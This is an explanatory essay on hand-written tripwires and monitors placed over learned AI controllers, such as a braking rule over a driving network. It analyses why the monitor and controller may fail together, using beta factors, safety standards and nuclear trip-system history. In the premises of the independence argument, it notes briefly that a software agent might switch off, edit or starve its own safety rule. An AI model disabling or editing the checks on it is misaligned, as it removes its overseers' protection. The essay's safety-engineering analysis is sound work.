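# Hard-coded tripwires as an independent safety layer over learned AI controllers

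## What a tripwire is and the argument for trusting it

A tripwire is a small, fixed, hand-written rule that monitors a machine's controller, or the machine's surroundings, and triggers a preset protective action when some quantity crosses a limit. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence. Nuclear plants have reactor trip systems, and railway signals go to "stop" when any of a list of faults appears. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a dedicated safety system for the ATLAS detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the routine control system.

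Engineers now place such rules over learned controllers. A learned controller chooses its actions using a trained policy, usually a neural network, rather than one written by hand. It may steer a vehicle, run a chemical plant or, as a software agent, issue commands on a computer. The hope is that a simple rule will overrule the controller when it goes wrong, so people can use it where mistakes could do serious harm without first proving it safe. That depends heavily on whether the rule and the controller fail at the same times.

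### A braking rule over a neural network

A neural network can drive a car along a motorway while a second program, a few lines long, monitors the gap to the vehicle ahead and brakes if the gap is too small or closing too fast. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) describes a simulation of this arrangement. The network in the simulation had learned to control the car's speed by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

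The rule computes two times. Time headway is the distance divided by the car's own speed. Time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed. Each sets a minimum braking force on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | No minimum | Half force | Full force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | above 1.6 s | at 1.0 s | 0.5 s or less |
| Time to collision | above 2.5 s | at 1.5 s | 1.0 s or less |

Straight lines join the points, except that the headway minimum starts with a jump to 0.2 at 1.6 seconds. The car then applies the largest of three values: the two minimums and the network's braking output.

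Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 108 km/h, and is 36 metres behind another. Its headway is 1.2 seconds, which gives a minimum of 0.4. If the car in front is also travelling at 30 metres per second, the gap is not closing and the time to collision does not change that minimum. If the car in front is stationary, the time to collision is also 1.2 seconds, and the minimum rises to 0.8. The rule needs both quantities because time to collision alone does not detect tailgating at equal speeds.

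Braking is the protective action here. In other systems it is a veto on one command, a switch to a backup controller, or a shutdown. A demand is a situation in which harm will follow unless the protective action happens. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives a version of this definition that testers can apply, in which the monitor should intervene if and only if continuing with the controller's proposal would violate a safety condition that the testers fixed beforehand. This definition doesn't depend on what the monitor did, so testers can score the monitor afterwards for missed demands and for spurious trips, which are firings when no protective action was needed. The scoring is awkward in practice because once the brakes have come on, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Some evaluators therefore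 record simulated runs and replay them with the monitor switched on.

Two measures of a tripwire's worth are easily confused. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that a protective system fails to act correctly on a randomly arising demand. A braking rule that works on 999 of every 1,000 demands has a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Coverage is the share of the controller's dangerous failures that the tripwire turns into a safe outcome. A braking rule could have an excellent pfd but poor coverage if the controller usually failed by drifting into the oncoming lane, where braking for the car ahead does not help.

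*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines the closest published measures to coverage. A monitor's safety gain compares the monitored system with the same system without the monitor, and its residual hazard compares the monitored system with an ideal one. If safety scores run from 0 to 1, the gain can range from −1 to 1. It is negative when the monitor makes the system more dangerous, for example when a rule makes a car brake hard on a motorway that is clear ahead but has a lorry close behind.

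### Neighbouring arrangements

Many monitors for neural networks are themselves built with machine learning. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, regard simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors. Their example, which any engineer could check, is a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. On a public road, the same laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, and a vehicle that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. Designers therefore use learned perception inside the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept this where perception without AI is difficult, provided that the monitor differs from the software it guards. Such a monitor may be well worth having, but an argument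 based on the simplicity of the rule does not support it.

Unlike a tripwire, a human overseer can recognise dangers that no programmer foresaw. But people stop watching closely when a machine nearly always works. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites this "vigilance decrement" as a reason even handing control back to a driver is problematic.

A third relative of the tripwire is a constraint that operates only during training. Kuutti and colleagues also used their rule this way. While a network was learning, the rule overrode its unsafe actions and penalized each breach. The researchers then tested the finished networks with the rule switched off and found that they drove more safely than networks trained without it. One small network could not learn to drive by reinforcement learning alone, but with the rule's help it learned to drive without collisions. Training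 this way improves the controller, but it does not add a second component that would also have to fail before anyone got hurt.

The tripwire proper has many engineering forms, and the vocabulary is a mess. The main ones are these:

- A safety bag, in the usage of Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, is any architecture that can prevent a failure of the AI from producing a hazardous state.
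- In a monitor and actuator pair, which *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) specifies formally, a monitor cross-checks the main component's computations against its inputs and sends it a shutdown signal on finding an error.
- The Simplex architecture has an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that chooses between them, an arrangement that *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces back to the safe testing of new controllers.
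- Runtime assurance is the broader practice of bounding an unverified controller's behaviour during operation, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that avoids the ground by a predefined roll and pull.
- A shield, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), stops a learner from taking actions that violate a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen.

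Some of these contain much more than a small rule. The Boeing 777's secondary controller, for instance, is based on the control laws of the older 747. In all of them, the safe controller does not have to match the advanced one, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to Simplex. A backup for the motorway car only has to keep it from hitting anything, even if the car does not reach its destination.

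### Why engineers find the arrangement attractive

Engineers normally establish that a critical component is safe by understanding it almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they want to minimise trust in the learned parts. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains part of the difficulty. Engineers can check an ordinary component against a written specification, but a learned component's specification is, in effect, its training data, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Formal methods exist for a few narrow properties of neural networks but do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

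Testing is a slow way to establish that something is very rare. Jackson and colleagues write that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people less often than human drivers do, and any change to the software invalidates the evidence. Proving conventional code correct also takes a lot of work. They cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose verification took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. The braking rule is far smaller, consisting of two divisions, a few comparisons and a maximum.

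Winther and Fredriksen make the most confident case for exploiting this difference. Suppose a plant already has a verified safety function, adequately independent of its control system, and the operator replaces the control system with an AI. In their view, the main new problem is reliability, because the AI may trip the safety function more often and interrupt production. They consider safety unchanged as long as the operator can show that the new parts do not affect the safety function. They think much the same approach would work for cars, with collision avoidance running on lidar or radar and "simple rule-based logic".

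### The independence argument

Several claims hide inside that confidence. Set out separately, they are these.

1. The rule is so simple that it almost certainly contains no faults. An engineer can work through every branch of the braking formulas by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby have a phrase for guards of this kind, "possibly perfect".

2. The rule covers the hazards that matter. Somebody has listed the ways in which the controller's errors could hurt people, and the protective action deals with them. For a car that only ever follows other cars down a motorway, hitting the vehicle in front is most of the list.

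3. The rule receives true inputs and can reach the actuators without going through the controller. The distance comes from a sensor that the network cannot corrupt, and the brake command has its own path. This is easy to get wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that in standard Simplex designs the conversion of raw sensor data into usable quantities happens outside the safety controller, so everyone is still trusting the perception software.

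4. The rule fires in time, and its action leads somewhere safe. At 30 metres per second, a car that can brake at 9 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. If a stationary vehicle first comes into the sensor's view at 36 metres, the rule calculates exactly what its designers intended and the car crashes anyway. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the design of the switching condition the key challenge in a Simplex system.

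5. The rule's effectiveness does not change when the controller changes. Winther and Fredriksen assert this outright: an architecture that assumes nothing about the AI's inner workings stays just as safe, in their view, while the AI goes on learning in service. The shielding paper makes a related but weaker claim, that a shield does not depend on the intricate details of the learning algorithm.

6. The controller cannot act on the rule. It cannot switch the rule off, edit it or starve it of data. A network whose only output is a braking or acceleration command has no means of doing so. A software agent that can run commands on the computer where its own restrictions are stored may well have the means.

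From these the argument concludes that the two failure probabilities multiply. Say that on one trip in 1,000 the network gets into a situation where it would hit the car ahead, and that the rule fails on one such demand in 1,000. A million trips then produce 1,000 demands and, on average, one collision:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

People want this to be true because it would greatly reduce the testing required. A run of about 3,000 demands without a failure supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Supporting 1 in a million directly, by driving the whole system, would take about three million trips without a collision. If multiplying the two pfds is legitimate, two test programmes of about 3,000 demands each could support the same figure.

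The process industries routinely do this kind of calculation, which they call layer of protection analysis. The method estimates how often an accident will happen with the protective layers in place and compares the result with a target. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) teaches independence between the layers as one of the method's rules, to guard against dependent failures. An analyst has to establish that independence before counting a layer's protection in the estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby run the calculation with 1 in 10,000 for each part, get 1 in 100 million, and call the reasoning simplistic. University of York guidance on machine-learned components for autonomous vehicles advises developers not to assume that failures are independent.

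The first two premises are in some tension, because a designer can often strengthen one only by weakening the other. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions, but they argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot meet all three requirements. Their example is falling snow. A rule that treats snowflakes as obstacles will brake unnecessarily, and a crude filter that discards snowflakes may also discard a real obstacle. A filter good enough to distinguish the two is likely to be too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues propose that the main controller select signed sensor readings as evidence that its action is safe, so that the monitor has only to check the evidence, which is easier.

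The more serious gap is between the premises and the conclusion. If all six premises held without exception, the rule would never fail, and there would be no failure probability to multiply. Engineers presumably mean that the premises nearly always hold. That is enough for a low pfd, averaged over some set of test demands, but multiplying that pfd by the controller's failure rate also requires the exceptions to be no more common when the controller is failing. Suppose the braking rule's rare failures happen mostly in heavy snow, and the network also fails more often in heavy snow. The rule might then fail on one in ten of the demands that the network actually generates. A million trips would bring 100 collisions instead of one, even though each component had passed its own test. Reliability engineers have a standard allowance for such shared failures, the beta factor, and the argument depends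 on how large it should be when one of the two components is a neural network.

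## What independence means and how common causes are counted

Multiplying the two failure probabilities requires independence of one particular kind, and the evidence engineers usually offer is for another.

Statistical independence is a matter of frequencies. Two components have it if the chance that both fail equals the product of their separate chances:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B)$$

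A passenger who learned that the network had just failed would then have no reason to change the odds on the rule.

Two components are independent in the engineering sense if they share no parts, people or causes. Engineers look for a shared power supply, sensor, computer or programmer. An auditor can check much of this by reading drawings and following cables.

Conditional independence lies somewhere between the two. It holds if the failures have nothing to do with each other once the situation is fixed:

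$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid s) = P(A \mid s) \times P(B \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the situation, such as a particular snowstorm. Careful engineering separation makes conditional independence plausible, but it does not make the components statistically independent, because the situation varies and may be bad for both at once.

### Two separate systems in the same snow

Suppose a car has a neural network that drives using cameras and a braking rule that uses a laser. Different companies built the two systems, which have separate computers and power supplies. A stationary vehicle ahead is a demand on both systems, and either can prevent the collision by braking. Heavy snow is falling during 2% of these demands. In snow, each system misses the vehicle 5% of the time, and their misses are unrelated. In clear weather, neither misses.

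Each system's pfd is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two pfds gives 1 in a million. The true chance that both miss is

$$0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.00005$$

or 50 in a million. The two systems have no part in common and neither has broken down, yet they fail together fifty times as often as the multiplication predicts.

An engineer could reply that the snow is a shared cause, so the systems were never independent in the engineering sense either. That is a fair use of the words, but it makes the engineering check much harder to pass. Besides snow, which is easy to name, the auditor would have to name every other feature of a road that makes a stationary vehicle hard for both systems to detect, including features nobody has thought of, and wiring diagrams would not help identify them.

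Dependence can also make joint failure less likely. If the network failed only in snow and the rule only in low sun, they would never fail together. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, measure dependence by dividing the actual chance of joint failure by the product of the separate chances. The ratio is 0 for components that never fail together and 1 for statistically independent ones. It is largest when every failure of the better component coincides with a failure of the worse one. For two components that each have a pfd of 1 in 1,000, that maximum is 1,000, and the ratio in the earlier snow example is 50.

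Statistical independence is a single point on that scale. Littlewood and Povyakalo argue that an assessor might reasonably be 90% sure that a pair does no worse than independence, but could hardly be 90% sure that the pair is exactly independent.

### Common causes and cascades

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from a shared cause. Analysts distinguish the root cause, which explains why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected the others. Suppose a technician calibrates a car's laser and radar with a faulty instrument, and both then report distances that are too long. The root cause is the faulty instrument. The coupling factor is the maintenance schedule, under which the same technician calibrated both sensors on the same afternoon. The garage could buy a better instrument, and it could also have different people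 calibrate the two sensors on different days with different tools, which would protect against other mistakes too. Common coupling factors include design, hardware, installation, maintenance and environment.

Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) point out in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that identical copies of a program offer no protection against a software fault if they receive identical inputs. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference units with the same hardware and software. A number overflowed in the backup unit, which shut down as designed, and the active unit shut down just afterward for the same reason. In 2020, all three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, disabling the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of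 the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other observed case of the problem.

A hand-written rule and a neural network avoid this form of coupling because they don't run the same code, but they may still have other things in common. Ashmore and colleagues, citing the aviation software standard DO-178C, note that any work developers finish before the two versions diverge, such as a single set of requirements, can put the same error into both.

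A cascading failure, by contrast, begins in one component and spreads to another. In the calibration example, neither sensor harmed the other. If the network's computer short-circuited and took down a power supply that the rule also used, the failure would be a cascade. It would also be a cascade if the network sent so many messages over a shared data link that the rule's distance readings arrived late. The remedy is to separate the rule from the network. Diversity helps little here, because even a rule that is very different from the network can share its power supply.

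The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) distinguishes between random single failures and common-cause failures due to hidden design defects in digital systems. Random single failures are likely to occur during a plant's life, so designers have to analyse what other failures each one could cause. The NRC holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these common-cause failures are, though engineers can still work out their consequences.

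### The beta factor

Plenty of analysts need a number anyway, and the simplest way to get one is the beta factor. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that take its redundant partners down with it. If each of two components has a pfd of *p*, then β*p* is the shared part and (1 − β)*p* is the part that strikes each component separately. Both fail if the shared cause occurs, or if the separate failures happen to coincide:

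$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the shared term is 0.00005 and the coincidence term is 0.0000009. The total is about 5 in 100,000, some fifty times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared term. The table lists joint failures per million demands for several values.

| Beta | Each component has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 | Each component has a pfd of 1 in 10,000 |
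|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 10 |

If each component becomes ten times less likely to fail, the pair becomes a hundred times less likely to fail under independence, but only about ten times less likely with any of the other betas in the table. Beta also limits how much the second component can help. With a beta of 0.05, it cannot reduce the failure probability by more than a factor of 20, however reliable it is. A third identical component adds almost nothing, because in this model the shared cause makes all three fail.

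The joint failure rate for a beta of 0.05 is almost the same as in the snow example, where 5% of each system's failures coincided with the other's. An analyst with only the failure log would have estimated a beta of 0.05 and got that rate about right without learning that snow was involved. The model is therefore useful even when the common cause is unknown, but a beta is only as reliable as the log or judgement it came from.

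Some betas come from records of multiple failures, which the nuclear industry has collected for decades on pumps, valves, breakers and similar equipment. Others come from a checklist in an annex to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers score a design on factors such as physical separation, diversity and maintenance procedures, then convert the total into a beta. The result is usually 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the logic that processes their signals. The annex covers only hardware-related failures.

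### Alpha factors

The basic beta model treats a shared failure as all or nothing, which is too crude for groups of three or more. Alpha factors record how many components each event involved. In a group of *m* components, α*ₖ* is the fraction of failure events in which exactly *k* of them failed:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m}$$

where *nₖ* is the number of such events. Imagine a braking rule that takes its distance from three sensors and needs at least two of them to work. A log of 100 failure events has 94 in which one sensor failed, 4 in which two failed and 2 in which all three did. The alphas are 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02, and the rule lost its distance reading in six of the 100 events. An analyst who counted only the total failures would have found two.

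With one controller and one tripwire, the refinement hardly matters, because either one fails or both do. Alphas and betas can then easily be converted into each other. If 97 of 100 failure events involve one component and 3 involve both, α₂ is 0.03. Those 100 events include 103 component failures, 6 of them shared, so beta is 6/103, or about 0.058.

Nuclear analysts have also tried to estimate separate alphas for separate causes, such as bad maintenance or a design error, but this leaves very little data for each cause. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (2026), many of the cause-specific values depend mostly on assumptions analysts made before seeing any failures, and the uncertainties are wide. The institute also considers extreme environmental stress better modelled as a separate hazard than as a common-cause parameter, which would apply to the snow.

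### Why the figures don't carry over to a rule and a network

Data are thin for pumps and much thinner for a hand-written rule paired with a neural network. The available figures also describe a different kind of pair. The NRC says the groups in its models usually consist of similar components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. A beta from such a group mostly reflects those similarities. A rule and a network share few of them, so the beta could be too pessimistic. They may also have things in common that pump logs don't record, such as a hazard left out of both the rule and the training data, so the beta could equally be too optimistic.

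The basic model can also give impossible results when the components' failure rates are very unequal. Suppose the network fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the rule on 1 in 100,000. Applying a beta of 0.05 to the network's failures gives 5 joint failures in 100,000 demands, even though the rule fails only once in that many. Some analysts apply beta to the smaller pfd, or to the geometric mean of the two, but nobody derived these conventions from the behaviour of networks.

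A more basic problem is that the controller's own mistakes usually create the demands on a tripwire, whereas two identical trip channels in a reactor respond to faults outside themselves. The analyst therefore needs to estimate the probability that the rule fails given that this particular network has just failed. Calling this probability a beta is harmless, but decades of valve records do not help estimate it, and a newly retrained network has no operating record.

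### Putting a number on doubt

Without data, engineers sometimes rely on caution elsewhere in the calculation. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe talks with engineers who were licensing a two-channel protection system that needed a pfd no worse than 1 in a million. The engineers claimed 1 in 10,000 for one channel and 1 in 100 for the other, and multiplied the two figures. They believed both claims were so cautious that the result would still be safe if the channels were modestly dependent.

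Littlewood and Povyakalo were sceptical, since this sets caution about one thing against optimism about a very different thing without measuring either. They suggest asking the assessor for a probability, *d*, that the two channels are worse than independent. In the worst case consistent with that doubt, every failure of the better channel coincides with a failure of the other. If *p*_A is the smaller pfd, the chance that the system fails on a demand is then at most

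$$(1-d)\,p_A p_B + d\,p_A$$

If two channels each have a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and an assessor has 10% doubt about their independence, the bound on the system's pfd is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the product of the two. The formula has nearly the same form as the beta model, and a 10% doubt raises the pfd about as much as a beta of 0.10. But beta is a fraction of failures, while the doubt is the assessor's uncertainty, so testing can reduce it without any change to the machine. After 2,000 demands on the whole system without a failure, the bound falls to about 2 in 100,000.

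The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the assessor's initial doubt. For channels with pfds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, supporting a claim of 1 in a million takes 43,667 failure-free demands if the assessor starts with 10% doubt, but only 1,055 with 1% doubt. Good evidence of diversity could therefore replace more than 42,000 tests. However, it is hard to know what evidence would justify 1% doubt rather than 10%, particularly when one channel is a network whose workings nobody fully understands.

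### How standards turn independence into credit

Engineers seldom calculate any of this for a controller and its safeguard. They follow a standard that sets how much credit they may take, and then have to argue that the components are independent enough to justify it.

The process-industry standard IEC 61511 grades automatic safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each higher level, up to SIL 4, lowers that range by a factor of ten. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that can prevent the accident by itself, regardless of what started the trouble or what the other layers did. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers multiply the frequency of the initial failure by each layer's pfd. If a reactor's cooling control fails once in ten years, and a relief valve and an automatic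 shutdown each fail on 1 demand in 100, the analyst expects one accident in 100,000 years.

Before multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, the engineers must assess common-cause and dependent failures among the layers, and between the layers and the ordinary control system. The standard permits a qualitative assessment, so in practice a layer that passes gets full credit, as if its dependence on the others were zero, and a layer that fails gets none. Because each layer is assumed to be only modestly reliable, ignoring any remaining dependence causes less error than it would with more reliable layers. If 5% of the failures of two 1-in-100 layers are shared, they fail together about six times as often as they would if they were independent, compared with about fifty times for two 1-in-1,000 layers.

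IEC 61511 also limits how much safety credit engineers can claim for the control system itself. Unless they build it to the same standard as a safety function, they cannot assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), or claim that it reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten when it serves as a protection layer. A learned controller used as the plant's control system would face the same limits, however well it had performed in tests.

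Carmakers use ISO 26262, in which automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A, the least demanding, to D. Below A is "quality management" (QM), or ordinary good development practice. The levels specify how carefully engineers must work, and they are not multiplied together. Engineers may split one requirement between two components that can each satisfy it alone. A level D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, each split adds up to 4.

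The split into D and QM suits a tripwire. The engineers develop the rule to level D and the network under ordinary quality management, and they take no credit for the network in meeting that requirement. It then does not matter how the network's failures correlate with the rule's, provided the rule covers the hazard and has a very low pfd. This is much safer than multiplying two middling pfds, but it loses the main advantage of multiplying, which is that neither component has to be extremely reliable.

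Any split requires a dependent-failure analysis. Engineers look for plausible causes that could defeat both components, including shared resources, shared input data and parts of the same type, and must rule out or control each one. The standard calls the absence of cascading failures "freedom from interference". Independence also requires the absence of common-cause failures. Running the rule and the network in separate memory partitions on one chip may achieve freedom from interference, but they are not independent if both read the same list of detected objects. Splitting also does not change the targets for random hardware failures.

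Neither standard gives engineers a way to measure how different two designs are. Ashmore and colleagues report that DO-178C treats the degree of dissimilarity between two programs as not usually measurable, so aircraft developers normally count dissimilarity as extra protection on top of their other work. MIL-HDBK-516C, an American military airworthiness handbook, requires the probability of a common-mode failure in some flight systems to be "extremely remote", by default one in a billion, and developers must verify this with fault trees and hazard analysis. Ashmore and colleagues found no detailed information in the handbook on how best to protect against such failures.

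### Standards written for AI

The newer AI standards build on these older ones. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, came out in December 2024 and extends ISO 26262, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*. In aviation, a joint European and American document on AI was due at the end of 2026.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, discusses hand-written monitors. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report describes a simple non-AI backup that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, and a supervisor that keeps the AI's outputs within limits. It warns that limits which are too simple can restrict a learned component until it merely mimics the limiter, leaving little reason to have it.

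The report says developers may build the monitor with or without AI. If they use AI, they are to justify the arrangement by considering how independent the monitor is of the main system. The same passage sets no such condition for a monitor without AI. The older standards still apply to that monitor, but a designer who read only this passage could conclude that a hand-written rule is independent because it is hand-written. The snow example shows why writing a rule by hand doesn't by itself make it independent.

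For redundant networks, the report suggests using simulation to show that common-cause failures are absent. For a joint probability of failure on demand of 1 in a million, the simulation would need as many failure-free trials as a direct test of the whole system, and snow would have to occur as often in the simulation as on the real road.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor with actual requirements, was still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The German standards body DIN states in *Artificial intelligence* that the specification's scope explicitly includes non-AI safety functions that keep a system using AI safe.

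Until that appears, much depends on how engineers classify a guarded controller under TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition assigns usage level D to AI that has no impact on a safety function because it is sufficiently segregated and its behaviour is sufficiently controlled. At this level, existing safety standards suffice for any kind of AI, and the AI may keep learning in service. Level C is for AI that is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly. Here learning has to stop before deployment, and the report identifies no adequate methods for the least understood class of AI.

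Winther and Fredriksen's case for an AI that keeps learning in service depends on the AI being at level D. But the extra trips they expect from it point to level C, for which the report's own example is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. More frequent demands raise the accident rate even if, as a defender of level D could argue, the safety function itself is unaffected. A safety function that fails on average once in 1,000 demands allows one accident in 1,000 years if the controller needs it once a year, and about one in 19 years if the controller needs it every week.

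## What nuclear regulators require of a diverse backup

A reactor trip system is a tripwire that monitors pressures, temperatures and water levels and can shut the reactor down. It has redundant channels, and engineers build and test it to strict standards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still requires plants to have additional equipment of a different design in case the whole trip system fails. NRC staff and the industry had been arguing about this for years when a trip system failed.

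### Two breakers at Salem

Salem Unit 1, in New Jersey, is a pressurised water reactor built by Westinghouse. Electric power holds its control rods above the core, and when the power stops, the rods drop and shut the reactor down, which engineers call a scram. In 1983 the power passed through two circuit breakers, and opening either one would have dropped the rods.

On 25 February 1983, the water in a steam generator fell below the level at which the reactor should trip. The protection system sent a valid trip signal to both breakers. An undervoltage device on each breaker should then have opened it, but both devices failed and the breakers stayed shut. The control room showed a demand for a scram, which the operators took for a faulty indication. They then noticed the low water level and tripped the reactor by hand. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*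 (Minogue, 1983) reports that the manual shutdown came after 30 seconds, with no core damage or release of radioactivity. At full power, operators have between 40 and 100 seconds to do this, depending on the plant's design. The manual trip worked because each breaker had a second opening device, a shunt trip, which the operators' switch activated and the automatic signal did not.

The same breakers had failed three days earlier, on 22 February. The NRC's *ACRS Meeting Minutes of the Electrical Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (1983) explain that nobody noticed because an operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so the reactor shut down as expected. The plant restarted on 25 February with both breakers still defective, and its staff did not discover the first failure until the 26th.

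The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the undervoltage devices. Salem had no preventive maintenance programme for these breakers and had not classified the devices as safety-related. The devices also delivered only slightly more torque than the breakers needed. The wear was the root cause, and the poor maintenance of both breakers was the coupling factor.

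An NRC task force estimated that trip breakers at American plants other than Salem failed about once in 1,000 demands. If two such breakers failed independently, both would fail on about one demand in a million. Plants needed their trip systems about ten times a year, so a double failure would have occurred at a given plant once every 100,000 years on average. Salem had two in four days, although the second adds little evidence because nobody had repaired the fault that caused the first.

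The unnoticed failure led to a broader argument about backups. NRC staff were considering telling operators to trip the reactor by hand at any sign of a scram demand and to check afterwards whether the automatic system had worked. E. Epler, a consultant to the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, called this dangerous, because an immediate manual trip would conceal failures of the automatic system. The staff replied that operators shouldn't troubleshoot while the reactor is at power. Both sides had a point, and a good record of which system acted would satisfy both. The NRC later required plants to be able to diagnose unscheduled shutdowns before restarting. A braking rule over a neural network needs a similar record, because a fault in the rule can go unnoticed if the network always brakes in time.

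### A diverse cure for bad maintenance

The task force's main remedy was a diverse scram system for Westinghouse reactors. W. Kerr, who chaired the advisory subcommittee, asked how this fix matched the problem, since the same task force had blamed poor maintenance and poor management.

The staff answered that the diversity requirement addressed one aspect of the problem. They said Westinghouse's design was prone to common-cause failures because the automatic signal relied on a single kind of opening device, and that other programmes would deal with maintenance and management. This seems right, since a device with a different mechanism would have worn differently and might well have worked that day. But technicians who neglect one device can also neglect a second, and a diverse pair requires them to follow two sets of instructions.

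By 1990 the NRC's staff were emphasizing the design more. Miraglia (1990), in *Request for CRGR Review of the BWROG Appeal of the Staff Position*, reports their view that Salem "resulted largely from inadequate equipment diversity".

The NRC gave Westinghouse plants some diversity by making them connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well as the undervoltage device. In July 1983 its staff also proposed a separate scram system for these plants, although their own analysis found that the benefit only marginally exceeded the cost. The current regulation requires that system only at pressurised water reactors from two other manufacturers, so Westinghouse plants are exempt, even though Westinghouse made the breakers that had failed.

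The NRC's *Issue 115* records a similar choice from two years later. Five circuit cards that carry the trip signal to the undervoltage devices had failed at Westinghouse plants. Using a beta factor of 0.01, NRC staff estimated that adding a different kind of driver would cut the system's common-mode failure probability from 2.6 to about 1.5 in 100,000. Westinghouse then traced all five failures to poor maintenance and testing, during which technicians had accidentally shorted a coil. It added a fuse to the card so the same mistake would trip the breaker.

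The staff did not expect the fuse to reduce risk as much as diversity would, but the NRC eventually closed the issue without new requirements. A second, different driver might have protected against future mistakes as well as the known one that the fuse addresses.

### From sensor output to final actuation device

The NRC published its rule in June 1984 as section 50.62 of its regulations. An anticipated transient without scram is an upset that engineers expect during a plant's life, such as a loss of feedwater, followed by a failure of the reactor trip system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* prescribes different equipment for different reactors:

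- Every pressurised water reactor needs a backup that automatically starts auxiliary feedwater and trips the turbine.
- Those from Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox also need a second scram system.
- Boiling water reactors need a second means of triggering control-rod insertion, a system that injects a neutron-absorbing boron solution, and an automatic trip of the recirculation pumps.

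The feedwater backup helps the plant survive if the control rods fail to insert, by removing heat and limiting the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. Because it does this without inserting the rods, it provides functional diversity, which protects against some failures that a second set of breakers would not, such as rods that are physically stuck.

The feedwater backup must be diverse from the trip system, and independent of it, "from sensor output to final actuation device". Those words leave both ends of the chain open to sharing. Adler (1986), in *AMSAC Generic Design Package*, reproduces the NRC's evaluation of the Westinghouse version, which spells out the consequences:

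| Part of the chain | May the backup share it with the trip system? |
|---|---|
| Sensors and the lines leading to them | Yes |
| Sensor power supplies | Yes, if the design prevents a common failure |
| Isolators, which stop electrical faults from spreading | Yes, after tests under the worst fault conditions |
| Logic that decides whether to act | No |
| Power supply for that logic | No |
| Circuit breakers that start auxiliary feedwater | Yes |

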